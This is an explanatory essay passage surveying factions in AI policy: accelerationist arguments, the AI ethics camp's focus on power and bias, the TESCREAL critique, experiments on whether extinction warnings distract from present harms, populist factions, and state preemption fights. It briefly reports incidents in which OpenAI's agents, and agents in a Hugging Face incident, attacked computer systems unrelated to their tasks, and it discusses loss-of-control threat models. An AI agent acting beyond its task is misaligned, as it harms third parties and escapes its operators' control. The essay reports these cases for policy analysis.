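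Andreessen's argument about who benefits from safety rules comes from *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay a16z published in June 2023. It borrows an economists' story about Prohibition, in which Baptists wanted to ban alcohol for moral reasons and bootleggers welcomed the ban because they could make money selling it illegally. In his version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are those who profit from that fear, such as large companies that want rules their smaller rivals can't afford. Regulatory capture is when an industry gets its regulator to serve its interests. Andreessen claims this happened after the 2008 financial crisis, when Congress passed a law meant to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", and the same banks became much larger.

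If a safety licence costs $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue pays a thousandth of it, while a startup with $20 million pays all of it. Legislators can avoid much of this disparity by applying the rules only to the largest developers. Industry can also use its influence to prevent rules, as the weakening of Trump's 90-day review suggests.

Andreessen also fears what a regulator might do with its power. He thinks that because AI runs on ordinary computers and widely known mathematics, stopping its spread would require a world government that monitors every computer. He concludes from his experience with social media that once officials can restrict the worst speech, they and activists will keep asking for more restrictions. He expects AI to become "the control layer for everything", which would give enormous power to whoever decides what it may say. Improve the News'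 *David Sacks Says AI Threat is 'Orwellian' Not Existential* gives the current Republican version of this argument, that state laws against algorithmic discrimination force developers to censor their models.

The comparison with social media is imperfect because many people who fear extinction have no interest in policing speech, and MIRI's off switch isn't meant to control what chatbots say. But the switch would require governments to monitor private computing on a scale they have never attempted, so Andreessen's fear of a powerful regulator still applies.

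### How AI can be both imminent and safe

Accelerationists often expect AI to improve as fast as the safety camp does. The manifesto says humanity is "poised for an intelligence takeoff". It's consistent to believe this and still consider the danger small, because the chance of catastrophe depends on two separate things:

chance of catastrophe = chance of superhuman AI soon × chance that people lose control of it if it comes

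Someone who puts the first at 90 per cent and the second at 1 per cent gets a risk of 0.9 per cent. Someone who agrees about the first and puts the second at 95 per cent gets about 86 per cent. The premise that allows short timelines and low risk is therefore that even very capable AI will remain a tool under human control. (A post-humanist could accept a high chance of losing control and not regard it as a catastrophe.)

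Andreessen defends this premise in the a16z essay by calling the fear that AI will decide to kill people a "category error". He argues that evolution made animals fight to survive and that nobody has put AI through anything similar. He describes AI as code that people own and control, and says it won't come alive any more than a toaster will. He also says the fear is unscientific because those who hold it don't say what would prove them wrong.

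This is an argument, so the common complaint that he dismisses catastrophic risk without one is unfair to the essay. The complaint fits the manifesto better, where he lists "existential risk" among the names for a campaign against technology and doesn't discuss it. His complaint about testability has some force against MIRI's theory, which is hard to test in advance. The toaster comparison is weaker, because MIRI's argument doesn't require AI to be alive or to want anything, and the agents that attacked other systems in the Hugging Face incident weren't alive.

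Sacks instead argues from competition. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces an August 2025 post in which he said that "doomers" had expected one model to improve itself rapidly and leave the rest behind, but that the leading models performed similarly, kept overtaking one another and were developing different strengths. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) quotes him as saying that five American companies were competing vigorously, but conceding that this could change. His evidence counts against a sudden takeover by a single AI, but it is weaker evidence that several equally powerful systems would be safe. Amodei also now says that AI has begun to speed up the development of its successors.

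By September 2026 Sacks thought fear of AI was turning into "a panic", as he told CBS News (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). He wanted developers to be responsible for safety, which is a reasonable division of labour if AI stays under their control. But if they might lose control of it, everyone else has an interest in how careful they are.

### Positions on policy and present harms

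If AI is a tool, the main danger is people who misuse it. Andreessen accepts that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. He would enforce existing laws, since hacking and making biological weapons are already crimes, and use AI for defence. Vitalik Buterin's reply to the manifesto, *My techno-optimism* (2023), developed the idea of using AI for defence into "defensive accelerationism", which favours technologies that protect people. Punishing misuse afterwards is less reassuring for a biological weapon than for bank fraud, because a prosecution can't undo an epidemic.

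The camp's support for open weights follows from its views on markets and power. If anyone can run a model, no company or government can decide alone what AI is for, and startups can compete without training their own. In his 2023 plan, Andreessen wanted no regulatory barriers to open-source AI. He also thinks restrictions are futile, because the knowledge is already everywhere. This argument is more convincing for the methods than for the most powerful models, which take a great deal of money and computing power to train.

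On regulation, Sacks opposes what he calls a "DMV for AI", after the American driving licence offices known for long queues. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI,'* answers that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. The Tech Right distrusts central control but supports federal preemption of state AI laws, since a company that sells a model nationwide might otherwise have to follow fifty sets of rules.

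Competition with China is the camp's most urgent reason for speed. Andreessen argues that the greatest risk is China becoming dominant, because the Chinese Communist Party sees AI as a means of controlling its population and intends to export that system. Fortune (2026) reports that Sacks regards demands for more safety measures as a way of giving up the race. Someone who thinks AI will remain controllable has good reason to care who controls it. The argument doesn't work for those who agree with MIRI that a superintelligence would kill the winner of the race too.

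The camp mostly treats present harms as exaggerated or as problems that more technology will solve. On jobs, Andreessen rejects the "lump of labour" fallacy, the belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work. When machines make goods cheaper, people spend the savings on other things, which creates new jobs. He adds that even if AI were better than people at everything, it would make economic sense to use AI where its advantage was greatest and leave other work to people. Under this principle, called comparative advantage, people could still find something useful to do, but they wouldn't be guaranteed a good wage. If machines can do the same job for a dollar an hour, few employers will pay a person much more. On inequality, Andreessen says owners of AI make the most money by selling it to everyone, as car and phone makers did.

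Prospect complains that accelerationists and those who fear extinction both focus on a distant future and pay too little attention to the people whose knowledge is missing from the data used to train AI.

### Disagreements within the camp

People who want to beat China disagree about selling it chips. According to Justen, the Tech Right thinks sales would "entrench the American tech stack", meaning that other countries would build their AI on American hardware and software. Opponents of sales argue that chips are what Chinese companies most lack. They include national security hawks, who also see China as a rival but don't particularly want to accelerate AI. The two sides disagree about whether China would be weaker if it depended on American chips or if it had to develop its own. Nvidia, whose chief executive spoke at the *All-In* summit in September, also has an obvious interest in selling.

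Open weights divide the camp along business lines. Investors in startups want free models to build on and fear that big companies will use safety rules against them. OpenAI is one of those big companies and keeps its most advanced models closed. Yet both sides fund the same political network, Leading the Future. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, reports that Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman gave another $25 million. The two sides can cooperate despite disagreeing about open weights because both oppose state regulation.

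Nationalism fits badly with the original e/acc. Someone who wants intelligence to spread through the universe in whatever form works best shouldn't care much whether the first superintelligence is American or Chinese. But Jezos and bayeslord thought centralised control was bound to fail, which gave them a reason to prefer American capitalism to Chinese surveillance. The investor Joe Lonsdale, introducing Verdon on his podcast, gives e/acc a more patriotic tone by presenting it as the start of a cultural and technological renaissance in the West. Voters who like that idea may be less keen on e/acc's idea of leaving the human body behind.

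### Commercial interests

Many leading accelerationists would make money from the policies they support. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, and Verdon founded one. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) accuses Sacks, who has extensive AI investments, of steering policy to benefit the industry. In *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm*, Hashim (2026) found that two of the three directors of a group campaigning against AI regulation are senior executives at Craft Ventures, which Sacks founded.

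Andreessen replies that self-interest leads markets to spread technology, since greedy companies want as many customers as possible. He also argues that people who earn salaries or grants for warning about AI are bootleggers too. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Sacks blames public hostility to AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" with $1 billion behind it. Safety organisations do receive large sums from a few donors, and Anthropic has commercial interests, so neither camp can dismiss the other just by pointing to its funding. Financial interests matter more when outsiders have to trust a claim they can't check, such as a company's assurance that its unreleased model is safe. Sacks's proposal to leave safety to developers would make the public rely on such assurances more often.

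## The AI ethics camp's positions and the case for them

In the mid-2010s, researchers found that some AI systems already in use by companies and courts treated people differently by race. Justen traces the AI ethics camp to this work, especially to 2016 findings of racial bias in facial recognition and prison sentencing tools.

A sentencing tool can be unfair even if it is, in one sense, equally accurate for everyone. In a made-up example, a tool labels some defendants "high risk" in two groups of 1,000 people. In each group, 80 per cent of those with the label reoffend, and 80 per cent of those who reoffend had been given the label. But reoffending is more common in Group 1.

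| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders labelled high risk | 400 | 160 |
| Others labelled high risk | 100 | 40 |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled | 20% (100 of 500) | 5% (40 of 800) |

Someone in Group 1 who would have stayed out of trouble is four times as likely to be labelled "high risk". To equalise these error rates, the designers would have to let "high risk" mean something different in each group, or catch a smaller share of reoffenders in one of them. Somebody has to choose which kind of fairness matters more, because mathematics can't settle it, and defendants rarely get to make that choice. The data may also be misleading. If police arrest people in one group more often for the same behaviour, the records will exaggerate how often that group reoffends.

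Researchers in this field soon had their own conference, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), and a policy organisation, the AI Now Institute. They influenced the Biden White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru helped to introduce "model cards", documents that describe what a model is for and how well it performs, and many developers now publish them.

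Gebru's career helps explain why the camp distrusts AI companies. According to Communications of the ACM, she joined Google in 2018 hoping to change it from within. She left in 2020 after writing a paper on the dangers of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Google said she had resigned, but she said she was fired. She then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), because she thought the incentives in industry and in the elite universities tied to it didn't allow the work she wanted to do. The Next Web's *Can Timnit Gebru's new lab challenge Big Tech's control over AI research* reported that foundations provided DAIR's initial budget of $3.7 million.

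The camp therefore has a separate history from AI safety, which began with the Extropians and LessWrong. In a commentary that OODA Loop republished, the author objects to talk of a "schism" between AI safety and AI ethics because the word implies they were once one group.

### Harm follows power

DAIR set out its values in a 2022 research philosophy. DAIR's *Second Year Anniversary* lists the seven principles: community, trust and time, knowledge production, redistribution, accountability, interrogating power, and imagination. Oldenburg and Papyshev quote DAIR's view that progress should be "based on community needs, not on market demands, marketing hype, or technical possibilities". People from the communities concerned help choose the research question, design the study, carry it out and publish it. DAIR thinks researchers should pay them, because taking part is work. It also defends a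 right of refusal, meaning people may decide that nobody should build a system even if it would work.

One reason to let affected people decide is that they know things developers don't. A company that sells hiring software hears from the employers who pay for it. Applicants the software wrongly rejects may never find out why, so they can't complain. Andreessen, following Hayek, also argues that knowledge is scattered, but he trusts markets to collect it. The ethics camp can answer that markets mostly respond to what customers want, and rejected applicants aren't customers.

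The principle is harder to apply when the people affected disagree. For example, nurses may oppose a diagnostic system that their patients want, and someone has to decide whose view counts for more.

*Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025), a report for the AI Now Institute, extends the argument to the whole industry. Around 2012, it became clear that more data and computing power could substantially improve AI. A few large technology companies already controlled both, so they could hire the best researchers, dominate the main conferences and steer the field towards ever larger models. Start-ups now depend on the same companies for computing power and access to customers. Brennan and colleagues therefore think it matters less whether ChatGPT is useful than whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society.

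They also argue that AI is mostly "used on us, not by us". Banks, employers and courts use it to make decisions about people who often don't know about it and can't challenge the result. More accurate software wouldn't solve this problem. A facial recognition system that worked equally well on people of all races would make it easier for police to identify everyone at a protest. The phrase fits immigration enforcement and hiring much better than chatbots, which many people use by choice and find helpful.

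The report's contributors included Gebru, a nurses' union, civil liberties lawyers and antitrust campaigners. Justen calls this wider coalition "Bluesky AI", after the social network, and says its newer complaints are about energy and water use, copyright and the effect of AI on critical thinking. Its members seem to him to have an even stronger dislike of AI products than people who think AI may end the world.

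### Superintelligence as a sales pitch

The camp's third argument is that talk of superhuman AI benefits the companies building it. *The AGI Mythology*, a chapter of AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power*, calls artificial general intelligence (AGI) "the argument to end all other arguments". If a machine will soon solve climate change, the emissions from its data centres seem justified. The promise of AGI also gives investors a reason to keep spending and governments a reason to help the companies or leave them alone.

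The promise is also hard to test because its meaning keeps changing. Amodei has described "geniuses in a data center" making scientific discoveries, while an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits. The chapter compares this with the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s. The American government spent a billion dollars on that programme, partly because it feared Japanese dominance, but the programme failed to meet its goals.

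The institute thinks warnings of extinction also help to sell AI, because they present flawed products as almost all-powerful. The companies' behaviour partly supports this. The heads of three of them signed the 2023 statement on extinction, which committed them to nothing, but not the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence. However, accelerationists blame the same warnings for public hostility and demands for regulation, which are bad for sales. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation for the rise in investment, which is that ChatGPT made people excited about AI and its success then led to more concern about extinction.

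Even if the warnings help companies, they could still be true. A drug company profits when people believe its drug works, but we find out whether it does by running a trial. The institute has some evidence that bears directly on whether the warnings are true. In a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers by the Association for the Advancement of AI, reported in March 2025, 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Someone who agreed with them could still expect AGI soon by another route.

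### From the argument to the six issues

According to Bristow and colleagues, one of the main differences between the ethics and safety camps is how probable they think uncontrollable AI is. People in the ethics camp tend to think the probability is negligible, if not zero, for the foreseeable future. But the argument from power doesn't depend on this forecast, or on long timelines. If AI were about to surpass people at most work, it would matter even more who owned it, and the AI Now Institute agrees that AGI would concentrate power further. A person could therefore hold both the ethics camp's central belief and the safety camp's timelines.

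The camp gives present harms priority because people are already suffering them and because they may last. Ethan Zuckerman argues in Prospect that the systems companies build now will shape what people know for a long time. One large collection of training text came from 15 million websites, with patents, Wikipedia and English-language newspapers among its leading sources. Paying attention to what such a collection leaves out is also long-term thinking.

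The camp wants binding rules for AI already in use, including ways for people to opt out and challenge mistakes. Oldenburg and Papyshev credit this outlook with influencing the European Union's AI Act. Brennan and colleagues also want stronger competition policy. They welcomed the American government's antitrust cases against Google and Meta, and its request that a court make Google give up Chrome. Antitrust policy fits the argument from power well, but it could worsen the danger the safety camp fears, since five companies racing to build superintelligence may be more reckless than one. The camp also has a clear reason to oppose federal preemption, which could remove state laws against algorithmic discrimination. AI populists on the right oppose preemption too, partly for other reasons.

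The camp's premises don't settle whether developers should release model weights. A small organisation could adapt a released model to a language that no large company serves, and outsiders could examine it for bias. But the organisation might have to rent computing power from the same large companies, in which case the release would spread power less than it seems to. If someone used the model to make pornographic deepfakes, the victim might find nobody to hold responsible. Published weights also don't show what was in the training data or how much the company paid the people who labelled it. A member of the camp could, without contradiction, demand openness about data and labour while opposing the release of the weights.

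Brennan and colleagues think companies use the idea of an arms race with China to win subsidies and avoid scrutiny. The AI Now Institute adds that fear of extinction has encouraged export controls by suggesting that China must not get such a dangerous technology. This is an objection to one reason for the controls, but someone who worries about surveillance could support them for another reason, to avoid supplying chips to a state that watches its citizens closely.

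### TESCREAL and its critics

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the safety and accelerationist camps grew out of the same ideologies. They call these TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres explained the idea in a June 2023 Truthdig article, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. Transhumanists want to use technology to create improved "posthumans", and Torres treats the next three ideologies as variations on that aim. Rationalism is the movement around LessWrong. Longtermism, which grew out of effective altruism, gives great moral weight to people who may live in the distant future.

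According to Torres, people in the safety and accelerationist camps both dream of an abundant civilisation spreading through space, and see superintelligence as the quickest way to get there. Yudkowsky thinks superintelligence will probably kill everyone first, while Andreessen thinks the danger is very small. Andreessen has accepted the label "TESCREAList", and for a time had it in his Twitter profile.

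Gebru and Torres developed the argument in a 2024 paper, which Jaiswal (2025) summarises in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. They trace transhumanism to twentieth-century eugenicists who wanted to improve the human stock, including Julian Huxley, president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. They also point to overlapping membership, a shared belief that AI will bring either paradise or doom, and a preoccupation with IQ. On DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* page, they conclude that prejudices such as racism and ableism remain widespread in the movement to build AGI.

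Torres considers longtermism the most dangerous part because of the enormous number of possible future people it takes into account. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated that the future could contain 10⁵⁸ digital people. If so, lowering the risk of extinction by one part in 10⁴⁰ would save 10¹⁸ lives on average. Compared with that number, the 1.3 billion people living in poverty hardly count, and nearly any sacrifice by people alive today seems justified.

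Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepts part of this account. Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligence descended from humanity should spread to the stars. An outsider might miss these shared assumptions, just as a medieval peasant listening to Republicans and Democrats argue wouldn't know that both sides believe in elections. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who accepts one of the ideas as if they accepted them all, when plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman.

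Torres's definition in Truthdig makes this mistake easy, because anyone "linked to more than one" of the seven ideologies counts as a TESCREAList. By that test, an effective altruist who is also a longtermist belongs in the same category as an extropian cosmist, even if the two share no ideology. To show that the seven form a package, researchers would have to ask people about each belief separately and measure how well one predicts the others.

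Arithmetic about future people also matters less to the safety camp than Torres suggests. Ozy Brennan points out that people who worry about AI generally expect it soon and think it is a substantial danger. A 10 per cent risk of extinction would mean 800 million deaths on average among the 8 billion people alive now, which is reason enough to act. Longtermists who put the risk from climate change at one in a thousand could have more reason than others to cut emissions. On this view, the disagreement with Torres is mostly about how dangerous AI is.

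Some critics say the link to eugenics is a genetic fallacy, an attempt to discredit an idea by its origins. *Against TESCREALISM* argues by analogy that having a eugenicist for a great-great-grandfather doesn't make someone a eugenicist. This reply answers the historical argument, but not everything Gebru and Torres say. If members of a movement express racist views today, that is evidence about the movement now. Torres cites a racist email that Bostrom sent to the Extropian mailing list in the 1990s, for which he later apologised. One email is weak evidence about thousands of people.

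How people came to a belief can also affect how much weight their agreement deserves. A hundred people who reached the same conclusion separately are more convincing than a hundred who learned it on the same forum, which is a good reason to be cautious about a consensus on LessWrong. This applies less to Hinton and Bengio, who came to the issue from mainstream AI research, and it doesn't determine whether the argument itself is sound.

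Some critics of the attack on TESCREAL are on the left. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, speaking on Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times* (2025), compare the attack to a conspiracy theory. They want the left to develop its own futurism instead of leaving the subject to billionaires.

### Do warnings about extinction distract from present harms?

In March 2023, more than 30,000 people signed the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause in AI development. Critics replied that the letter gave speculative dangers too much attention and ignored harms that companies were already causing. This became one of the ethics camp's best-known arguments. It could mean that warnings about extinction make the public care less about present harms, or that they take up legislators' time or researchers' money.

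Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how such narratives affect the public. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants saw five news headlines with short introductions, all about extinction, all about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or all about AI's benefits, while a control group saw none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the results. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how serious they would be.

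As intended, the headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction argument were right about public opinion, the headlines should also have lowered ratings of immediate harms.

| Effect of extinction headlines on ratings of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
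|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 (first) | +0.12 |
| How serious they would be (1–10) | −0.42 (second) | +0.11 |
| How likely they are (1–10) | +0.36 (second) | +0.07 |

Most of the changes were increases. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so three or four would be expected to look significant by chance even if none were true. After they corrected for this, only the 0.18 increase was clearly significant. The fall of 0.42 in seriousness, the one result that supports the distraction argument, came very close but didn't reappear in the larger third experiment. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that a fall of more than about 0.2 points in that experiment is unlikely.

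Participants in the third experiment also thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the two kinds of harm about equally serious if they happened. Concern about present harms was therefore high enough for the headlines to reduce, but they didn't consistently reduce it. However, participants gave their ratings after reading only a few headlines, and months of alarming news might have a different effect.

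*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, goes too far in taking the experiments to show that the distraction claim "simply is not true". A participant can rate both kinds of risk nine out of ten, but a committee with one afternoon for AI has to choose which to discuss. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the results leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

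The risk of extinction from AI reached the political agenda in 2023. *Big bang, low bar* describes discussions of it in the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament before the British government's AI Safety Summit that November. Some politicians shared the ethics camp's concern. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, though it didn't rule out a catastrophe.

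But attention to one problem doesn't have to reduce attention to another. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, after a year of warnings about extinction, yet Oldenburg and Papyshev describe the Act as focused mainly on present harms. They also find that Britain's AI Security Institute works on bias and misuse as well as catastrophic risks. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* accepts that an executive who talks about distant dangers while resisting regulation could be a distraction. In that case, the resistance to regulation seems to do more harm than the warning.

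Coefficient Giving has put at least $530 million into AI risk, about 140 times DAIR's initial budget. The MacArthur Foundation's page *The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute* records a further $800,000 grant to DAIR in 2025. These figures compare one funder's total over many years with grants to a single institute, so they don't measure the funding gap between AI safety and AI ethics. They also don't show that one field took money from the other. Coefficient Giving focused on poverty earlier, so it might otherwise have spent the money on malaria nets rather than on research into biased algorithms.

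The camps may compete more for people. Bristow and colleagues report complaints from the ethics camp that its rivals have been better at recruiting students and placing sympathisers in influential jobs. They add that safety advocates dispute whether there is an imbalance of resources. To find out, researchers could count grants, hearings and new specialists in both fields before and after 2023. They would then need to estimate how many the ethics camp would have had without the warnings, which would be much harder.

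### Reform, refusal and more capable AI

Members of the camp disagree about whether to reform AI or reject it. Brennan and colleagues include both answers in *Artificial Power*, under the consecutive headings "It is time to build—just not AI" and "Another AI is possible". They hope for a world of collective thriving "with or without AI". The MacArthur Foundation's description of DAIR is closer to reform, since it says AI can be beneficial if people with diverse perspectives help produce it. Gebru and Torres oppose AGI but support well-defined systems built for a particular task. Oldenburg and Papyshev find that other critical scholars think AI's harms are so deeply embedded in society that reform is futile.

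The choice between reform and refusal affects policy. A reformer would want an independent audit of a hiring system and a right of appeal for applicants. Someone who favours refusal might see the audit as a way of making an unacceptable system respectable. Both can support a ban on police use of facial recognition, which may be why they stay in the same coalition.

Recent progress in AI also makes it harder to avoid disagreement about whether the technology works. In June 2025, Brennan and colleagues wrote that AI often failed at basic tasks in real use, that its factual errors were an intractable problem, and that no profitable uses were foreseeable. The AI Now Institute dismissed leading benchmarks as tests of closed-ended questions, citing the AI researcher Thomas Wolf's complaint that they reward obedient students rather than original thinkers. That November, *Humanity in the Age of AI*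 (El Louadi, 2025) still questioned every step in the argument from self-improving AI to extinction.

The claims about what AI can't do have not held up well. Models still make things up, but the best of them now carry out long technical projects and produce original research, and AI companies' revenues have grown quickly. People who argued against AI mainly on the grounds that it didn't work now need a different argument.

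The camp already had an answer that doesn't depend on AI being weak. Brennan and colleagues wrote that the industry's course would be harmful "whether or not the technology even works well". An employer who can replace staff with capable software has more power over them than one whose software keeps failing. Gebru and Torres make another argument that becomes stronger as AI improves. Engineers can test a bridge because they know what it is for, but nobody can write a complete set of tests for a system that is supposed to do everything.

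An ethics researcher could apply this to the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. On this view, OpenAI released an inadequately tested product that harmed other people, and it should be liable for the damage. The researcher would have to accept that the agents were capable enough to carry out the attack, but not that a superintelligence is coming or would want to kill anyone.

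## Populists, pragmatists and others who mix the positions

Many people who work on AI policy don't belong to any of the three camps. Gage, the executive director of the Higher Ground Institute, divides the field into six factions in a guide last updated on 6 November 2026. Three roughly match the camps: AI Safety, AI Ethics and the Tech Right, which inherited the accelerationist outlook. The others are the AI Populists on the left, the MAGA Populists in Donald Trump's base, and the Pragmatists, who work on the text of bills.

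Gage sorts groups by what they believe, who funds them and where they stand on the main disputes. Gage takes the spending figures from federal filings but draws the boundaries between groups by judgment, and invites corrections. Justen's guide puts ethics researchers in one broad coalition with other left-wing critics of AI, whereas Gage treats the AI Populists as a separate group with its own strategy.

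A forum post, *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public*, divides the debate into three groups, Doomers, Boosters and Realists. It argues that two of them agree against the third on almost every important issue. For example, Doomers and Boosters both think something like human-level AI could arrive within a few years, and accuse Realists of refusing to admit it. This grouping works well for people whose politics follow from a forecast, but not for populists, whose politics mostly don't depend on one.

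### Populists on the left and right

According to Gage, AI Populists start by asking who has power, while the other factions start from a view of what AI is. AI Populists believe most people are open to the technology but object to the oligarchy, corruption and climate damage that come with it. They take surveillance, deepfakes and job losses seriously, and also use these issues to recruit people to a wider campaign against concentrated wealth. Their main tactic is to demand a moratorium on new data centres, which they hope will make broader rules politically possible by slowing construction. Some in the faction think the moratorium is the wrong goal. Another proposal is a "token tax" on the units of text that models process, which would pressure AI companies to negotiate.

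Much of this resembles the ethics camp's argument about power, but AI Populists depart from the expected combination of positions because they don't need to dismiss catastrophic risk. They can therefore work with people who fear extinction. Guardrails Alliance, a populist super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections), spent $395,000 supporting Alex Bores, a congressional candidate whom AI safety donors also backed. Its largest donor at the time was an OpenAI employee. Teachers' unions fund it too, but organised labour is divided because construction unions want the jobs that data centres bring.

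MAGA Populists, named after Trump's slogan "Make America Great Again", want limits on AI companies even though they support Trump, who sides with the Tech Right. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* attributes this to concern about a tiny, unaccountable elite and about AI's effects on families, children and local communities. Their proposals include limiting minors' access to chatbots and restricting the construction of data centres. They are vaguer about protecting workers from automation, because that may require the kind of intervention Republicans usually oppose. More conventional Republicans, such as Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, share the concern of committed populists such as Senator Josh Hawley.

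Their influence is hard to judge. The group Humans First says it represents Trump's base, but *AI scrambles the political map* (Axios, 2026) cites people familiar with the administration who said nobody in the group had any influence in the White House. Leicht argues in *AI & Jobs* that turning against AI would be harder for Republicans than for Democrats because it would break up the alliance between the Tech Right and Trump's base.

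### Normal technology and defensive acceleration

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, mainly because companies must turn inventions into products, and people and institutions must then change how they work. Factories gained fairly little when they first replaced steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned buildings and retrained workers. Hospitals, banks and courts have further reasons to move slowly, because mistakes there can do serious harm and the law often requires caution.

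They also think people can control advanced AI with familiar methods, such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may do. To prevent misuse, they would put much of the defence outside the model. A marketer's request for a persuasive email often looks the same as a fraudster's, but an email provider can look for suspicious links and block known attackers. They are therefore wary of restricting who may have powerful models, which they argue would concentrate AI in a few companies. They think society would do better to make itself resilient to attacks and accidents.

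Narayanan and Kapoor share the accelerationists' low estimate of extinction risk and preference for openness, but not their short timelines. They share the ethics camp's concern about discrimination and inequality, but expect AI to be very useful. They also wrote a joint article about common ground with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. Justen doesn't count them as a tribe, because nobody holds conferences or spends millions lobbying for their combination of views.

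Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, mixes the positions in almost the opposite way. He takes short timelines and the risk of extinction seriously, but also fears that a government or company with a monopoly on AI could rule indefinitely. His answer to both dangers is defensive accelerationism, or d/acc. The "d" stands for decentralisation as well as defence. Buterin wants to speed up technologies that help people protect themselves without obeying a central authority, such as air filters that stop viruses from spreading, software that is much harder to hack, and tools that help readers check claims. If these work, society can let many people control powerful technology.

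The package therefore departs from the safety camp's usual combination of positions on open weights and central control. It depends on defence keeping up with attack, which the safety camp doubts is possible in biology. Better air filters also wouldn't help much against a superintelligence that had many other ways to kill people. As a fallback, Buterin suggested in a January 2025 follow-up building chips that could run only with regular authorisation from international bodies, so that the world could cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two in an emergency. The authorising bodies would have enormous power, but each authorisation would cover every chip or none, so it would be hard for them to disable only their rivals' chips.

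### Drafting bills

Gage's guide has less to report about the Pragmatists than about any other faction, partly because they spend nothing on elections. Their work matters because the factions use the same words for different things. "Safety" can refer to extinction, discrimination or the protection of children, and people in the Tech Right often hear it as an excuse for rules that favour big companies. "Accountability" can mean testing a model or breaking up the company that made it. A drafter has to replace these words with duties that a court can enforce.

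Drafting a specific law can produce agreement among people who would disagree about AI in general. Suppose a bill requires developers to report serious incidents within three days. Someone who fears a loss of control wants early warning, an ethics researcher wants evidence for victims, and a conservative parent wants to know what chatbots tell children. All three can support the requirement, and a pragmatist can write it without having any opinion about extinction, the safety camp's main reason for regulation.

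Child safety groups agree that AI companies should be accountable, but some disagree with digital rights groups about age checks. Fairplay and others want companies to verify users' ages. Digital rights groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, object that this would require people to show identification to use the internet. The Center signed a letter against age checks with Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group that campaigns for free markets.

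### The fight over preemption

The Tech Right tried three times in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI. Its first attempt, a moratorium in that summer's budget bill, would have penalised states with their own AI laws. Democratic senators Maria Cantwell and Edward Markey and Republican senators Marsha Blackburn and Susan Collins sponsored an amendment to remove it, which the Senate passed in July by 99 votes to 1. Steve Bannon and Marjorie Taylor Greene had campaigned against the moratorium, as had Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders.

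Opposition to preemption was weaker than the margin suggests. Blackburn had agreed to a compromise with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's chief supporter in the Senate, but withdrew because the compromise didn't do enough to protect children and artists. After the deal collapsed, Cruz also voted to remove the moratorium. The vote can't be used to measure constraint either, because so few senators dissented.

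In November, supporters of preemption tried to add it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. Justen reports that more than 290 state lawmakers signed letters against the plan, which also failed. In December, Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, threatened to withhold broadband funding, and directed two federal agencies to develop standards that would override state rules. David Sacks stood beside the president at the signing, while Bannon called the order "entirely unenforceable" and accused the technology industry of turning Trump's base against him.

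Sanders and Schneier (2026) wrote in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* that the order had "neutered" the states' power to regulate, which contradicts Bannon's view. An executive order doesn't repeal a state law, so its effect depends on whether the federal government wins its lawsuits and whether states give in to keep their funding.

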